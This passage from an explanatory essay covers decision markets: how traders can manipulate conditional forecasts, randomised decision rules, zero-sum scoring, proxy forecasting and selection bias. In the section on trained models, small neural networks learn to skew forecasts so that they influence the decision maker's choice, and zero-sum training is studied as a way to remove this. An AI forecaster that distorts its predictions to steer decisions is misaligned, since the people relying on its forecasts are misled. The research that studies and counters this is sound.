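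In that case the decision maker loses little, since the two actions are almost equally good. Pricing rules differ in how much worse the chosen action can be before the lie stops being profitable. With the quadratic score, a trader profits only if the new price is closer to the truth than the old one. The old price can't be below zero, so a trader can't profitably price an action above one that is more than twice as likely to succeed. If B has an 80% chance of success, A needs a chance of more than 40% for a trader to profit by pricing it above B.

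The logarithmic market maker, an automated market based on the logarithmic score, offers no such limit. Brown and McCormick (2026), in *Carroll Mechanisms*, give its pricing formula. If traders hold s $1 contracts on success and f on failure, the price of a success contract is

e^(s/b) / (e^(s/b) + e^(f/b)),

where b is a number chosen by the organiser, and a larger b makes prices harder to move. The cost function is b ln(e^(s/b) + e^(f/b)), and a trader pays the amount by which her purchase raises it. It follows that raising the price from a to r costs b ln[(1 − a)/(1 − r)].

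Suppose b is $100, developer B has a 90% chance of finishing on time and A has a 30% chance, but A's price has fallen to a tenth of a cent. A trader can raise that price to 90 cents by spending about $230, which buys her roughly 910 contracts because the first ones are so cheap. If the manager then hires A, the contracts are worth about $273 on average, so she gains about $43 by getting the manager to pass over a developer who is three times as likely to finish on time. If the price had started at a millionth of a dollar, about $230 would have bought her some 1,600 contracts, worth about $480 on average.

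Her cost levels off as the starting price falls, while the number of contracts she gets for it keeps growing. If an action has any chance of success, however small, and its rival is not certain to succeed, a low enough starting price makes overpricing the action worthwhile. An organiser could limit this by setting a minimum price. With a minimum of 1%, a developer would need about a 34% chance of success before anyone could profit by pushing the developer's price above that of a rival with a 90% chance.

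Othman and Sandholm could not remove the incentive to manipulate, so they looked for pricing rules that keep it as small as possible. Under the asymmetric quadratic rule, an honest expert expects a payment of p². A rule that pays an honest expert p³ on average is also proper, and it makes overpricing unprofitable unless the worse action has more than two thirds of the better one's chance. If the rule pays p¹⁰ on average instead, that threshold rises to nine tenths, so if B has an 80% chance, nobody gains by overpricing a developer whose chance is below 72%.

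However, a rule this strict pays almost nothing for information about unlikely successes. At $1,000 a unit, a forecaster who corrects a price from 80% to 90% expects to earn about $107 under the tenth-power rule, while one who corrects a price from 10% to 20% expects to earn a hundredth of a cent. A manager choosing between two options that are both unlikely to succeed would learn very little from such a market.

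These limits apply only to overpricing. A trader who knows that nobody will trade after her can still underprice the better action, and no rule of this kind limits how bad the result can be. Suppose B has a 99% chance of success and A has a 5% chance, but the market prices A at 20%. The last trader can push B's price to zero and lower A's to 5%. The manager then hires A, and under the quadratic rule the trader expects to earn $22.50 for accurately forecasting A's failure.

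## Does leaving the decision partly to chance restore honesty?

In the hiring example, the last trader has a reason to lie because her report can determine which market pays out. In 2011, Chen and colleagues found a way to remove that reason. The manager gives every developer some chance of getting the job, picks one at random according to those chances, and divides each trader's score by the chance the hired developer had of being picked.

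Suppose she hires the developer with the higher final price 95% of the time and the other one 5% of the time. If she hires the favourite, she pays traders about 1.05 times their usual score, which is the score divided by 0.95. If she hires the other developer, she pays 20 times the score. A trader's expected payment is therefore

0.95 × (expected score on the favourite ÷ 0.95) + 0.05 × (expected score on the other ÷ 0.05).

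The probabilities cancel, leaving the sum of the two expected scores. The same proof works for any number of actions, as long as each has some chance of being chosen. On average, the trader earns what she would earn if the manager could hire both developers and settle both markets, so under a strictly proper scoring rule she does best by reporting honestly.

Chen and colleagues compare the manager to an overworked teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If every question has some chance of being graded, and the assistant gives more weight to the questions that are graded less often, students have no reason to neglect any of them.

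### Why randomness alone is not enough

In that example, the market forecast is 60% for developer A and 80% for developer B. The last trader agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70%. With the weighting, she expects to gain $10 by honestly raising A to 70%. If she also falsely lowers B to 69% to make A the favourite, she expects to lose $12.10 on B, for a net expected loss of $2.10.

Without the weighting, the 95/5 rule hardly helps. An honest trader has a 5% chance of collecting on A, so she expects 50 cents. If she lies, she has a 95% chance of collecting on A and only a 5% chance of paying for her false report on B, so she expects about $8.90. To make this lie unprofitable by randomness alone, the manager would have to hire the lower-priced developer about 31% of the time. If the two developers were almost equally good, lying would cost the trader almost nothing, and the manager would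 have to toss a coin, which would make the forecasts useless.

Full support is necessary as well as sufficient. If the manager will never hire a particular developer, traders who disagree only about that developer expect the same payment from any given report, so no scheme can strictly reward each of them for honesty. Chen and colleagues also show that every scheme that strictly rewards honesty in a decision market uses some form of this weighting. The part of the payment that depends on the outcome has to grow as the action's probability shrinks.

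There are two partial exceptions. With a single expert instead of a market, a decision rule may exclude an action after certain forecasts. This has little practical use, because arbitrarily close to each of those forecasts there must be another after which every action has a chance of being chosen. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) describes a more promising case, in which a lender asks people which borrowers will repay and always lends to those who look safest. People who don't know what the others will report can't be sure who will get a loan, and their uncertainty can take the place of a random decision.

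### Randomising on one side of a trigger

A board that cancels its software project when the forecast is below 50% needs to know only what will happen if the project continues, so continuing is the only option that must always remain possible. The board could continue every project at or above 50% and give those below a one-in-ten chance of continuing, with the payment multiplied by ten if they do. An engineer who believes the chance of on-time delivery is 20% would then expect to earn $840 by reporting 20%, because the one-in-ten chance and the tenfold payment cancel out. She would expect $750 if she claimed 50% to keep the project going.

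The blogger dynomight, in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, suggests this kind of rule for a website that uses a market to decide which banned commenters' appeals to read. The site's owner would read every appeal priced above 25% and a random tenth of the rest, and bets on that tenth would be ten times larger. Hanson has instead proposed randomly rejecting a small share of accepted changes to deal with selection bias.

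### Bad choices, large payments and broken promises

Leaving the decision partly to chance means the decision maker must sometimes take an action she believes is worse. If A has a 70% chance of finishing on time and B an 80% chance, hiring A 5% of the time lowers the average chance by only half a percentage point. But for some decisions, even a small risk is unacceptable. Dynomight discusses a market on whether there would be nuclear war if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine, and hopes that NATO will not make that decision at random.

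The manager can make bad hires rarer, but only by risking larger payments. Her loss on a market that opens at 50% is usually limited to $250. If she gives a developer a 5% chance of being hired, that limit rises to $5,000, and at a 0.1% chance it rises to $250,000. Her average cost stays the same, but Chen and colleagues prove that her worst possible loss grows without limit as the smallest chance she gives any developer approaches zero.

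They also work out the best she can do on a fixed budget. Suppose both markets open at 50% and close at 70% for A and 80% for B. Before weighting, she could owe traders at most $160 on A and $210 on B. With $3,200 to spend, she must give A at least a 5% chance and B at least 6.6%, so she can choose A with 5% probability and B with 95%. Doubling her budget would let her cut A's chance to 2.5%.

Traders face the same extremes. Under the 95/5 rule, the honest trader who raises A from 60% to 70% gets nothing 95% of the time. She receives $1,400 if the manager hires A and A finishes on time, and owes $2,600 if A finishes late. She has to deposit $2,600 for an expected gain of $10. The proof assumes traders care only about their average earnings, but a cautious trader might well stay out. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) cites these erratic rewards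 and large possible losses as drawbacks of making bad choices rare.

The manager's promise may also be hard to believe. If the random draw picks A, she would still rather hire B, and hiring A could require her to pay 20 times the usual score. Chen and colleagues call hiring a slower developer for the sake of the market "simply not credible". Suppose traders suspect that she will hire the lower-priced developer only 1% of the time but will calculate payments as if the chance were 5%. The honest trader now expects $2 and the liar about $8, so traders again have a reason to lie. A public draw would make cheating visible, but someone would still have to make the manager hire A.

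Chen and colleagues point out that the decision maker can choose any probabilities she likes for the actions after seeing the final prices, as long as the traders trust her to give every action some chance of being chosen and to weight the scores correctly.

### Contracts that pay more for unlikely actions

Many traders are more used to buying contracts than to reporting probabilities, so Wenlong Wang and Thomas Pfeiffer adapt the scheme for them in *Securities Based Decision Markets*. If the manager gives A a 5% chance of being hired and then hires A, a contract on A finishing on time pays $20 instead of $1 if A does so. A trader who thinks A has a 70% chance of finishing on time values the contract at 0.05 × 0.7 × $20, or 70 cents, so its price still represents a probability.

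Unlike an ordinary conditional market, this one gives no refunds. If the manager hires B, traders lose whatever they spent on contracts about A. Traders who only buy contracts can't lose more than they paid, however unlikely A was to be hired, so they don't need to deposit more money.

The organiser takes on that risk instead. For $1, a trader can buy one contract on A finishing on time and another on A finishing late. The pair leaves the forecast unchanged and pays $20 if the manager hires A, so it is a fair bet on whether A is hired. Traders can buy as many pairs as they like, so the organiser can't know her largest possible loss in advance.

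Wang and Pfeiffer offer two ways to limit the organiser's loss. Traders could sell contracts to her instead of buying them from her, so that she pays at the start and they owe any later payouts. Her loss then can't exceed the combined limit for ordinary markets, which would be $500 for two markets with limits of $250 each. Or outside insurers could take over the lottery risk, probably for a fee, so that she could choose at random less often.

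### Running many markets and settling few

Another approach is to void the bets whenever the forecasts guide the decision. In dynomight's version, the decision maker rolls a 20-sided die. If it lands on 1 to 19, she returns all the stakes and decides however she likes, including by following the prices. If it lands on 20, the bets stand and she decides by tossing a coin. Traders can't influence which action she scores, so an ordinary proper score is enough to make honest reporting their best strategy. She needs larger payouts only to give them enough incentive to take part.

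The blog post *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* responds to the worry that conditional prices reflect correlation and not cause by proposing to settle only 0.1% of markets. To give traders the equivalent of a $10,000 subsidy, the organiser would have to put up $10 million whenever a market settled. The post suggests that an insurer might cover this for about $10,010. One reader suggested instead running 1,000 markets on different questions and settling one at random, which would remove the need for an insurer. Traders could stake the same money in all of them, since only one would count. dynomight suggests opening markets on a hundred proposed randomised trials, funding five at random to settle their markets, and using prices in the remaining markets to choose ten more trials to fund.

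Readers of the post objected that traders' money would be tied up for almost no return. At 5% interest, a trader who locks up $1,000 for a year gives up $50. If her market has a 0.1% chance of settling, then to break even she would need a $50,000 profit when it did. Sharing deposits across markets greatly reduces this cost, but traders might still demand more than 1,000 times the usual reward for such an unlikely payout. This approach would suit a research funder with hundreds of proposals better than a board with one software project.

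### Forecasters who care who gets the job

Chen and colleagues' proof assumes that forecasters have no stake in the decision. Suppose the last trader is a friend of developer A. Under the 95/5 rule, lowering B to 69% costs her $12.10 in expected score but raises A's chance of getting the job from 5% to 95%. She gains from lying if A getting the job is worth more than about $13.40 to her. Moving both prices to about 75%, with A just ahead, costs her only $5, which lowers that threshold to about $5.60.

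Weighting makes her expected score independent of the decision, but her expected private benefit still depends on A's chance of getting the job, which her report can change. With a 55/45 rule, the same lie would raise A's chance by only 10 points instead of 90, so her stake would have to be nine times as large to make lying worthwhile. But the forecasts would then have little influence on whom the manager hired. The incentive disappears completely only if reports can't change the probabilities.

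*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) likewise concludes that randomisation can't fix the incentives when the forecaster has a personal stake in the decision. The manager could still deduct the trader's benefit from what she pays the trader, as Boutilier proposes, but she would have to know how large that benefit was.

Markets that rarely settle can make this problem worse. If the manager settles 0.1% of markets by coin toss and doesn't increase the payouts, the $5 lie costs A's friend a quarter of a cent on average and almost guarantees A the job. Larger payouts would restore the penalty and give other traders more reason to correct the price.

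### An experiment with two urns

Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel (2017), in *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*, tested decision markets on people with no stake in the decision. A computerised decision maker's goal was to draw a black ball from one of two urns. Each urn held 100 balls, either 32 or 68 of them black. Participants knew the exact contents and traded in two markets, one for each urn, on the chance of drawing a black ball.

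The researchers recruited American workers through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and excluded nearly half for failing a test on the rules. The trading screen showed participants how much they could expect to earn in each market. In the first experiment, 398 people each traded alone for eight rounds under one of four decision rules. They earned about $2.49 on average.

Under the unconditional rule, the computer drew from both urns, and under the random rule, it tossed a coin to choose one, so neither rule gave participants a reason to manipulate prices. Under the deterministic rule, it drew from the urn with the higher price. Under the probabilistic rule, it was more likely to draw from the urn with the higher price, especially if the price difference was large. In about half the rounds, participants could have earned more under the deterministic rule by getting the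 computer to draw from the worse urn. On average, manipulation offered about five times the return of honest trading.

Participants did manipulate, but not very much. In rounds where manipulation could pay, the combined pricing error in the two markets was about 33 percentage points under the unconditional rule, and nearly 6 points higher under both the deterministic and probabilistic rules. In the other rounds, there was no significant difference. Over all rounds, the results were:

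| Decision rule | Worse urn had the higher price | Computer chose the worse urn |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unconditional | 17.4% | No choice |
| Random | 18.9% | 50.0% |
| Probabilistic | 21.5% | 40.2% |
| Deterministic | 21.8% | 21.8% |

Teschner and colleagues conclude that a probabilistic rule adds bad decisions without reducing manipulation. But the error rates imply that the computer in their experiment followed the higher price only about two thirds of the time, far less than under a 95/5 rule. A 95/5 rule applied to the same prices would have chosen the worse urn about 24% of the time.

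More importantly, they don't describe weighting the payments by the probability of the choice. They paid participants according to the market on the chosen urn and voided the other market. The experiment therefore tested randomness alone, which the hiring example suggests should do little to prevent manipulation, so it is not evidence against Chen and colleagues' scheme.

In a second experiment, Teschner and colleagues paired participants in the same two markets, with 92 people under the random rule and 94 under the deterministic one. A clock showed when each round would end, so participants could still try to manipulate the price at the last moment. This time, the researchers detected no manipulation. A trader who pushed down the better urn's price now risked losing money to a partner who pushed it back up.

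However, the second experiment was too small to show that a second trader eliminates manipulation. The deterministic rule changed pricing error by an estimated −0.6 points, with a standard error of 5.0, so the results are compatible with an effect as large as the one in the first experiment. Even when participants knew the right answer and had no reason to lie, their prices were often badly wrong, which would make modest manipulation hard to detect.

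The experiment shows that some people exploit the incentive when they trade alone and understand the rules, even for a couple of dollars. It provides less evidence about experienced traders with more money at stake. Teschner and colleagues admit that in practice runs even they were tempted to trade honestly when manipulation would have paid better, because traders are so used to pushing prices towards what they believe.

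The American Civics Exchange, a market in political outcomes, froze its prices once a month and awarded prizes based on them. In its first month, it found traders exploiting the last move by shifting prices just before the deadline, so it switched to a random, unannounced closing time on the final day. A decision market could do the same so that nobody could be sure of trading last, and this would be much less harmful than making its decisions at random. But a random close would not help when a trader had overpriced the worse developer and later traders could earn nothing by correcting the price.

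## Can honest advice be had without random decisions?

To hire the best developer, a manager only needs to know which one is best; she doesn't need an honest forecast for each one. She can find out in several ways without ever hiring someone at random.

### Paying for results

Chen and colleagues suggest that a company choosing between solar and wind energy could ask one expert which to invest in and promise her a percentage of the profit. Suppose she is promised 1%, and she expects a profit of $3 million from solar or $2 million from wind. She expects to earn $30,000 if she recommends solar and $20,000 if she recommends wind, so she recommends solar. The company can always follow her advice, because it doesn't need to test any forecast about the option it rejects.

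This works for any decision maker who wants to maximise the expected value of something measurable. More generally, Chen and colleagues prove that a suitable payment rule exists exactly when a convex function of the outcome probabilities can represent the decision maker's preferences. This condition excludes people who would rather gamble between two outcomes than have either for certain. For example, a manager with one promotion to give and two equally deserving employees may think a coin toss is fairest. But an expert whose pay depends on who gets the job can't expect more from the toss than from the promotion that pays her more, so she has no reason to recommend the toss.

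A profit share also gives some protection when the expert has an outside stake in the decision. If a turbine maker offers the expert $15,000 for a wind project, she will recommend wind, which is now worth $35,000 to her. If the company doubles her share to 2%, solar is worth $60,000 to her and wind $55,000, so she recommends solar again. The main drawback is that the company hears from only one person.

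### What a share in the result can't reveal

The company may also want to know what to expect from the plant it builds. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* shows that if the payment never gives the expert a reason to recommend a worse action, it can give her a strict incentive to reveal the expected value of the best action, but nothing else about its possible outcomes.

For example, an expert might believe that a plant will make $1 million for certain, that it has an equal chance of making nothing or $2 million, or that it has an equal chance of making nothing, $1 million or $2 million. The average is $1 million in each case, so an honest expert must expect the same payment, X, under all three beliefs. If she expected more for the certain million, she would still recommend that plant when a riskier one was very slightly better.

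Suppose she reports the three-way split whatever she believes. If it is her true belief, she expects to earn X. The three-way split is a mixture of the other two beliefs, with one-third weight on the certain million and two-thirds on the gamble, so X is a weighted average of what this report would earn her under each of them. The report can't earn more than X under either belief, or she would gain by lying. It must therefore earn exactly X under both, so she loses nothing by hiding how risky the plant is.

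Oesterheld and Conitzer also show that every payment scheme of this kind amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the project. Suppose each share pays $1 for every $1 million of profit. The first share costs one cent, the second two cents, and so on. An expert who expects solar to make $3 million buys 300 shares, which cost $451.50 and are worth $900 on average, so she expects to gain $448.50. If she expects wind to make $2 million and recommends it instead, she buys 200 shares and expects to gain only $199. She therefore recommends the better project, and the number of shares she buys shows how much profit she expects.

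The television network's asymmetric rule, which pays 2r − r² for a success and −r² for a failure, has the same form. An expert who reports r gets 2r shares, which each pay 1 if the show succeeds, for a price of r². Because a show can only succeed or fail, its expected value is its probability of success, so the network learns all it wants to know about the show it airs.

Experimenters have a similar problem when they pay people to say how confident they are in a choice, since the payment may change the choice. *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation* (Pęski and Stewart, 2025) studies which questions avoid this.

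With several experts, the company can give each of them shares, but it can't let any of them bet against the project, because an expert who did could profit from giving bad advice. It also can't pay experts for how much they change its mind. Suppose an oil company expects $2 million from site A and $1 million from site B, and a geologist discovers that A is worthless and B is worth $2 million. Her report changes where the company drills, but the best site is still worth $2 million, so she must earn the same on average as if she had found nothing. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest paying experts according to how useful their information is expected to be, as estimated before anyone knows what it is.

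These limits apply when there is no restriction on what each expert might know. If one expert's recommendation always settles the decision, the company can give that expert a share and pay a second expert to forecast the result, using an ordinary proper score. The second expert can't affect the decision, so she has no reason to distort her forecast.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

Giving forecasters a share in the result requires a measure of success. Hudson wants a method that doesn't need one, in which the forecasters only forecast and the decision maker chooses.

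An ordinary accuracy score can be dangerous when forecasts guide decisions. Hudson describes a hospital patient who has a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. Death without care is easier to predict than survival with it, so a single forecaster scores best by claiming that care would make things worse, which leads the hospital to withhold it.

Hudson's solution is to pay each forecaster their own score minus the average score of the others. Suppose the television network consults both Ruth and Sam, who agree that the drama has a 50% chance of success and the quiz 25%. It pays Ruth $1,000 times Sam's quadratic penalty minus hers, and pays Sam $1,000 times her penalty minus his. The network takes the more favourable forecast for each show, then airs the show with the higher chance of success on those forecasts.

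If both are honest, neither earns anything, so the network would have to add a flat fee to attract them. Ruth no longer gains if the network airs the more predictable quiz, because that would improve Sam's score as much as her own. She can't get the drama rejected by understating its chances either, because the network will believe Sam's forecast of 50%. If she exaggerates the quiz's chances to 51%, the network airs it and she expects to lose $67.60.

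Ruth and Sam can't settle on a shared lie either. If both give the drama 20% so that the quiz airs, either could report 50%, get the drama aired and expect to gain $90. If both give the quiz 60%, either could expect to gain $122.50 by honestly reporting 25% instead, because the network would still believe the other's 60% and air the quiz.

Hudson proves that this works for any number of actions and for two or more forecasters who share the same beliefs. In every equilibrium (a set of reports that no forecaster can gain by changing alone), the decision maker takes the action she would prefer if she knew what the forecasters know. The forecasts for that action are honest, and no forecaster gains by lying about the other actions.

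Large lies about a rejected action can even lose the liar money. If the quiz's true chance were 40% and Ruth reported zero, Sam could claim 51%, get the quiz aired and expect to win about $148 from her. With the quadratic score, she could safely understate the quiz's chances by only about 10 points.

Hudson also proves that only zero-sum payments can achieve this with a symmetric score. *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, a blog post about the same results, states more carefully that the payments must be zero-sum if they also strictly reward honesty about whichever action the decision maker takes.

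A decision maker who maximises expected utility can average the forecasts if there are two forecasters. With three or more, averaging can fail, because one honest forecaster may be unable to outweigh several who understate how good the best action is. She could also get strictly honest forecasts for every action by always choosing an action on which the forecasters disagree, but a tiny error in one report could then make her choose a terrible action. A safer way to learn about rejected actions is to randomise only among the actions she finds acceptable. Unlike Chen and colleagues' scheme, this doesn't require her to give every action a chance of being chosen.

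### Evidence from trained models

Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks in a simulated world with eight actions and eight outcomes. The decision maker, also simulated, was more likely to choose actions with better forecasts, and the training let the networks learn how their forecasts affected its choices. Networks trained on ordinary accuracy became very good at forecasting the outcome of whichever action the decision maker chose, but their forecasts across all actions got worse and the decision maker stopped benefiting from further training. With zero-sum training, accuracy and the decision maker's results kept improving. Zero-sum training also removed manipulation that a network had already learned. It did so faster than simply removing the incentive to manipulate when the competing forecasts differed slightly.

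The competing forecasts came from the same network, so the experiment provides little evidence about forecasters who know different things. The same limitation applies to Hudson and colleagues' 2026 experiments, which extend the competition to choosing what information to show. One expert proposes a simple set of outcomes, and a second may add detail. If the added detail changes the decision, the second expert wins and the first loses. In a test of this idea, Claude Opus 5 proposed software tests to help Claude Sonnet 5 judge which of two programs was better. When simply asked for tests, Opus supplied nearly 14 on average. Prompts that described the competition led to fewer tests and better judgments than ordinary prompts asking for brevity and relevance. However, Hudson and colleagues ran only the first turn of the game in this test, so no second expert challenged the choice of tests.

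### When forecasters know different things

Zero-sum scoring no longer removes the incentive to steer when one forecaster knows more than another. Suppose Sam knows nothing and gives both shows 50%, while Ruth knows that the drama has a 50% chance and the quiz 25%. The network averages their forecasts. If Ruth is honest, the drama airs and she earns nothing, because Sam's guess about it happens to be right. If she gives the drama 20%, its average falls to 35%, below the quiz's 37.5%. The quiz then airs, and she expects to win $62.50 from Sam. She wants the network to air the show on which she has the greatest advantage over him.

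A forecaster also has to consider what the decision maker's choice of an action would reveal about the other forecasters' reports. *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules* describes a long search for a scheme that works with private information and expresses doubt that one exists. The post suggests using copies of the same AI model, which would have the same information. But each copy would have to treat the other's forecast as beyond its control, even though both would make the same forecast.

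Ruth and Sam can't earn more in total by colluding, because their payments always add up to zero. But they also lose nothing in total by lying together, so a producer who bribed them both could get the quiz aired. A forecaster with a stake in the decision might not need an accomplice. If the network believes the more favourable forecast, Ruth can get the quiz aired for about $68 by exaggerating its chances. If the network averages the forecasts and Sam is honest, she can report zero for the drama and 26% for the quiz. The quiz then airs because its average is 25.5%, against 25% for the drama, and Ruth expects to lose only 10 cents.

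### Forecasting a substitute for the outcome

A decision maker can also score forecasts on something she will see whatever she decides. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* describes a hypothetical company choosing which of two product lines to produce. The company has a private test result for one of them. It asks experts to forecast that result, scores them against it, and then combines the final forecasts with its own result to make the decision. The experts' scores don't depend on which product the company chooses, so they can't raise their scores by influencing the choice.

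The company has to translate forecasts of its test result into forecasts of the product's success. Suppose each product has an even chance of succeeding and each test is right two times in three. An expert whose own test was positive thinks the product has a 67% chance of success, but only a 56% chance of passing the company's test. The company can recover the 67% if the tests' errors are independent and it knows how reliable the tests are. If the company's test and the expert's tend to be wrong in the same cases, the expert's forecast of the company's test may reveal little about the product.

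A noisy proxy also weakens the incentive to be accurate. At $1,000 per unit of score, raising her forecast of success from 50% to 67% would earn the expert about $28 on average if the company scored her on the product's success. Raising her forecast of the test from 50% to 56% earns her only about $3. Lying also costs her a ninth as much, so the method is more vulnerable to experts with a stake unless the company pays nine times as much for accuracy.

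A company without its own test result can give one adviser a share of the profit and use that adviser's information as the proxy. It could also ask two people to report their information and pay them when they agree, with a penalty for agreeing blindly. In either case, the people who supply the proxy must not collude with those who forecast it. Wang and Pfeiffer simulated the version in which the company has its own information. After about five million rounds of learning, the simulated company chose as well as a statistical model that had everyone's information. They have not tested whether people could learn to use the method.

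### Reporting without seeing other reports

The last trader in a decision market can manipulate it easily because she knows exactly what her report will do. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* removes this advantage by having everyone report at the same time. Three villagers privately tell a lender how likely each borrower is to repay, and the lender makes the loan if the average is above 50%. If the first and third villagers give a borrower 70% and 60%, the borrower gets a loan as long as the second villager reports more than 20%.

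The lender adjusts the logarithmic score so that a report exactly at this personal threshold earns nothing. If the villager reports r, her threshold is c and the borrower gets a loan, she receives

ln(r/c) ÷ ln(1/c) if the borrower repays, and

ln((1 − r)/(1 − c)) ÷ ln(1/c) if the borrower defaults.

If she believes the chance of repayment is 40%, she expects to earn about 0.07 by reporting that. If she believed it was 10%, she would expect to lose from any report above 20%, so she would have no reason to help the borrower get a loan. She doesn't know her threshold when she reports, so any lie could cost her money. This holds whatever she believes only if there is some chance that the others are favourable enough that the borrower would get a loan even if she reported zero.

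This fails when the lender can afford only one loan. Suppose the villager gives a second borrower an 85% chance and the other two villagers give that borrower 40% each. Honest reports average 57% for the first borrower and 55% for the second. If the villager reports zero for the first borrower, the second gets the loan and the villager expects to earn 0.17 instead of 0.07.

The solution is to pay each villager a fixed amount if the chosen borrower repays and charge her for any loss that her report causes the others. This charge comes from the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, a standard method in auction theory. Suppose each villager receives $100 for a repaid loan. If the second villager is honest, she expects $40 from the first borrower's loan and pays no charge, because the others prefer that borrower. If she lies to get the second borrower a loan, she expects $85, but the total that the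 others expect falls from $130 to $80. She pays the $50 difference and is left with $35, which is $5 less than if she had been honest.

Honesty is then at least as good for a villager as lying, even if she learns what the others said, and her uncertainty about their reports makes it strictly better. But no villager can have too much weight in the average. With an 80% threshold for loans, each must have less than a fifth of the weight, so the lender needs at least six villagers. The proof also assumes that villagers wouldn't change their beliefs if they learned what the others had reported.

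The model keeps recommenders separate from borrowers, but a recommender whose cousin wanted the second loan might pay $5 to help. In a field experiment published in 2021, Hussam and colleagues instead paid people when their recommendations closely matched those of their neighbours. This reduced the incentive to lie for family members but did not eliminate it.

| Method | What the decision maker learns | Main assumptions | If forecasters have a stake |
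|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the profit | Best action | Measurable success; one well-informed expert | Works if the share outweighs the stake |
| Shares at rising prices | Best action and its expected value | Measurable success; nobody profits from failure | Works if the gain from good advice outweighs the stake |
| Zero-sum scoring | Best action and a full forecast of its outcome | Forecasters have the same beliefs | Fails if the stake exceeds the cost of lying, which can be tiny |
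| Proxy forecasting | Pooled forecasts for all actions | Independent proxy with a known link to success; no collusion | Fails easily if the proxy is noisy |
| Simultaneous reports with charges | Best borrowers and each person's forecasts | Secret reports; no dominant forecaster; fixed beliefs | Fails if the stake exceeds the cost of lying |

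## Do prices in markets that may be cancelled show what an action would cause?

Traders who report their true beliefs can still mislead a decision maker because of selection bias. A conditional bet is cancelled unless she takes the action, so traders price it by considering only the cases where she does. Those cases may be unusually good or bad for reasons other than the action.

Anders_H (2015), in *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, imagines bets on whether North Korea will launch a nuclear attack on the United States if Hillary Clinton or Jeb Bush wins the 2016 election. The example has seven equally likely scenarios. Kim Jong Un keeps power in four of them, and in two of those four he attacks, whoever is president. The chance of an attack is therefore 2/7 under either candidate. But Clinton wins in three scenarios and Bush in four, with one attack in each group, so the bets should imply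 a 1/3 chance of attack if Clinton wins and a 1/4 chance if Bush wins. Clinton looks more dangerous only because Kim keeps power in two thirds of the scenarios where she wins but half of those where Bush wins.

One answer is to run separate markets for the case where Kim stays and the case where he falls. If he stays, an attack has a 1/2 chance under either candidate, and multiplying by the 4/7 chance that he stays gives the correct 2/7. But with ten such yes-or-no influences, each candidate would need 1,024 markets, and people would first have to agree on which ten influences to include.

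Market prices can reflect the reason for an action as well as its effect. Marginal Revolution's *From Prediction Markets to Decision Markets and Beyond* (2026) estimates from ordinary markets that Graham Platner, a Democratic Senate candidate, was lowering his party's chance of winning by about 10 points compared with an unknown replacement. The estimate is based on how two prices move together. If news raises the chance that he drops out by 20 points and the chance of a Democratic win by two, replacing him appears to raise the party's chance of winning by 10 points. As the post acknowledges, this assumes that the news didn't affect the party's prospects in some other way. The post recommends trading the conditional probabilities directly, but that would not remove the bias, because a scandal that drove Platner out might also hurt his replacement, and bets conditional on his leaving would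 reflect that.

### Two coins

Hanson discussed selection bias in a talk in 1999, and his 2002 slides list it first among the potential problems with decision markets. In a book edited by Hahn and Tetlock, Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz listed separating correlation from causation as one of five open questions about prediction markets. The later dispute is mostly about whether the bias remains when the prices themselves determine the decision. Since 2022, dynomight has argued that conditional prices don't show causes, and in 2025 called this futarchy's "fundamental flaw", using an example with two coins.

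Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being one that always lands tails. Each coin has its own conditional market, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if it lands heads. A day before the markets close, the organiser reveals whether coin B always lands heads or tails. At the close, she flips the coin with the higher price and cancels the other market.

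Suppose someone buys a contract on B for 90 cents before the reveal. If B always lands heads, its price rises, the organiser flips it and the buyer makes 10 cents. If B always lands tails, its price collapses, the organiser flips A and the buyer gets her 90 cents back. She expects to gain 5.9 cents and can't lose. The same reasoning applies at any price below $1, so traders should bid B up to nearly $1, even though flipping it has only a 59% chance of producing heads.

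Hanson works through the case with a decision tree that allows for mistakes. If the market picks the wrong coin a fraction α of the time after the reveal, the early price of B should be

0.59(1 − α) ÷ [0.59(1 − α) + 0.41α].

With α at 10%, that is about 93 cents. It falls to 59 cents only when α is 50%, because the choice of coin then does not depend on B's nature.

Bolton Bailey ran the experiment on Manifold, a site where people bet play money. According to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, an article in the site's newsletter, traders quickly pushed B to about 90%. Another user opened derivative markets on both coins to try to close the gap, but the main prices stayed far apart. Dynomight reported that the prices did reflect causality by the close, when everyone knew what kind of coin B was.

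Someone who waited for the closing prices and chose after the reveal would get heads 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.6 = 83.6% of the time, compared with 60% for always flipping A. Someone who acted on the early prices would flip B and get heads 59% of the time, one percentage point less than with A. The loss could be much larger if B were less likely to be the good coin, because the early price would approach $1 even if that chance were only 10%.

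dynomight then changed the timing so that the bias would last until the close. Each day the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30. If it is 1, she closes the markets immediately, and if it is 2, she reveals B's nature. Either event is equally likely to come first. Suppose B has the higher price before anything happens. In 100 repetitions, the markets close first in 50, and she flips B every time, getting 29.5 heads on average. The reveal comes first in the other 50, and she flips B only in the 29.5 where it is good. That makes 59 heads in 79.5 flips, so a contract on B is worth about 74 cents. By the same calculation, a trick coin with only a 43% chance of being good would still beat A.

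Hanson agrees that prices in both versions are badly biased and that taking them at face value would be a mistake. The Manifold newsletter, by contrast, compares the coins to gerrymandering, which is a real danger for republics but not a good reason to abandon them. It also points out that decision makers almost never know the exact odds or expect news about one option on a known date. But exact odds only make the calculation easier, and many real decisions do involve news with a known date, such as a court ruling or the result of a drug trial.

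The newsletter also reports a test that futarchy passed. Manifold users played rock-paper-scissors against a user called Tumbles, who fixed his move before each round's markets opened. The users' side always played the option with the highest price and won four games to three. But a side playing at random would win such a match half the time, so the result is weak evidence about selection bias or futarchy.

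### Can any payment scheme remove the bias?

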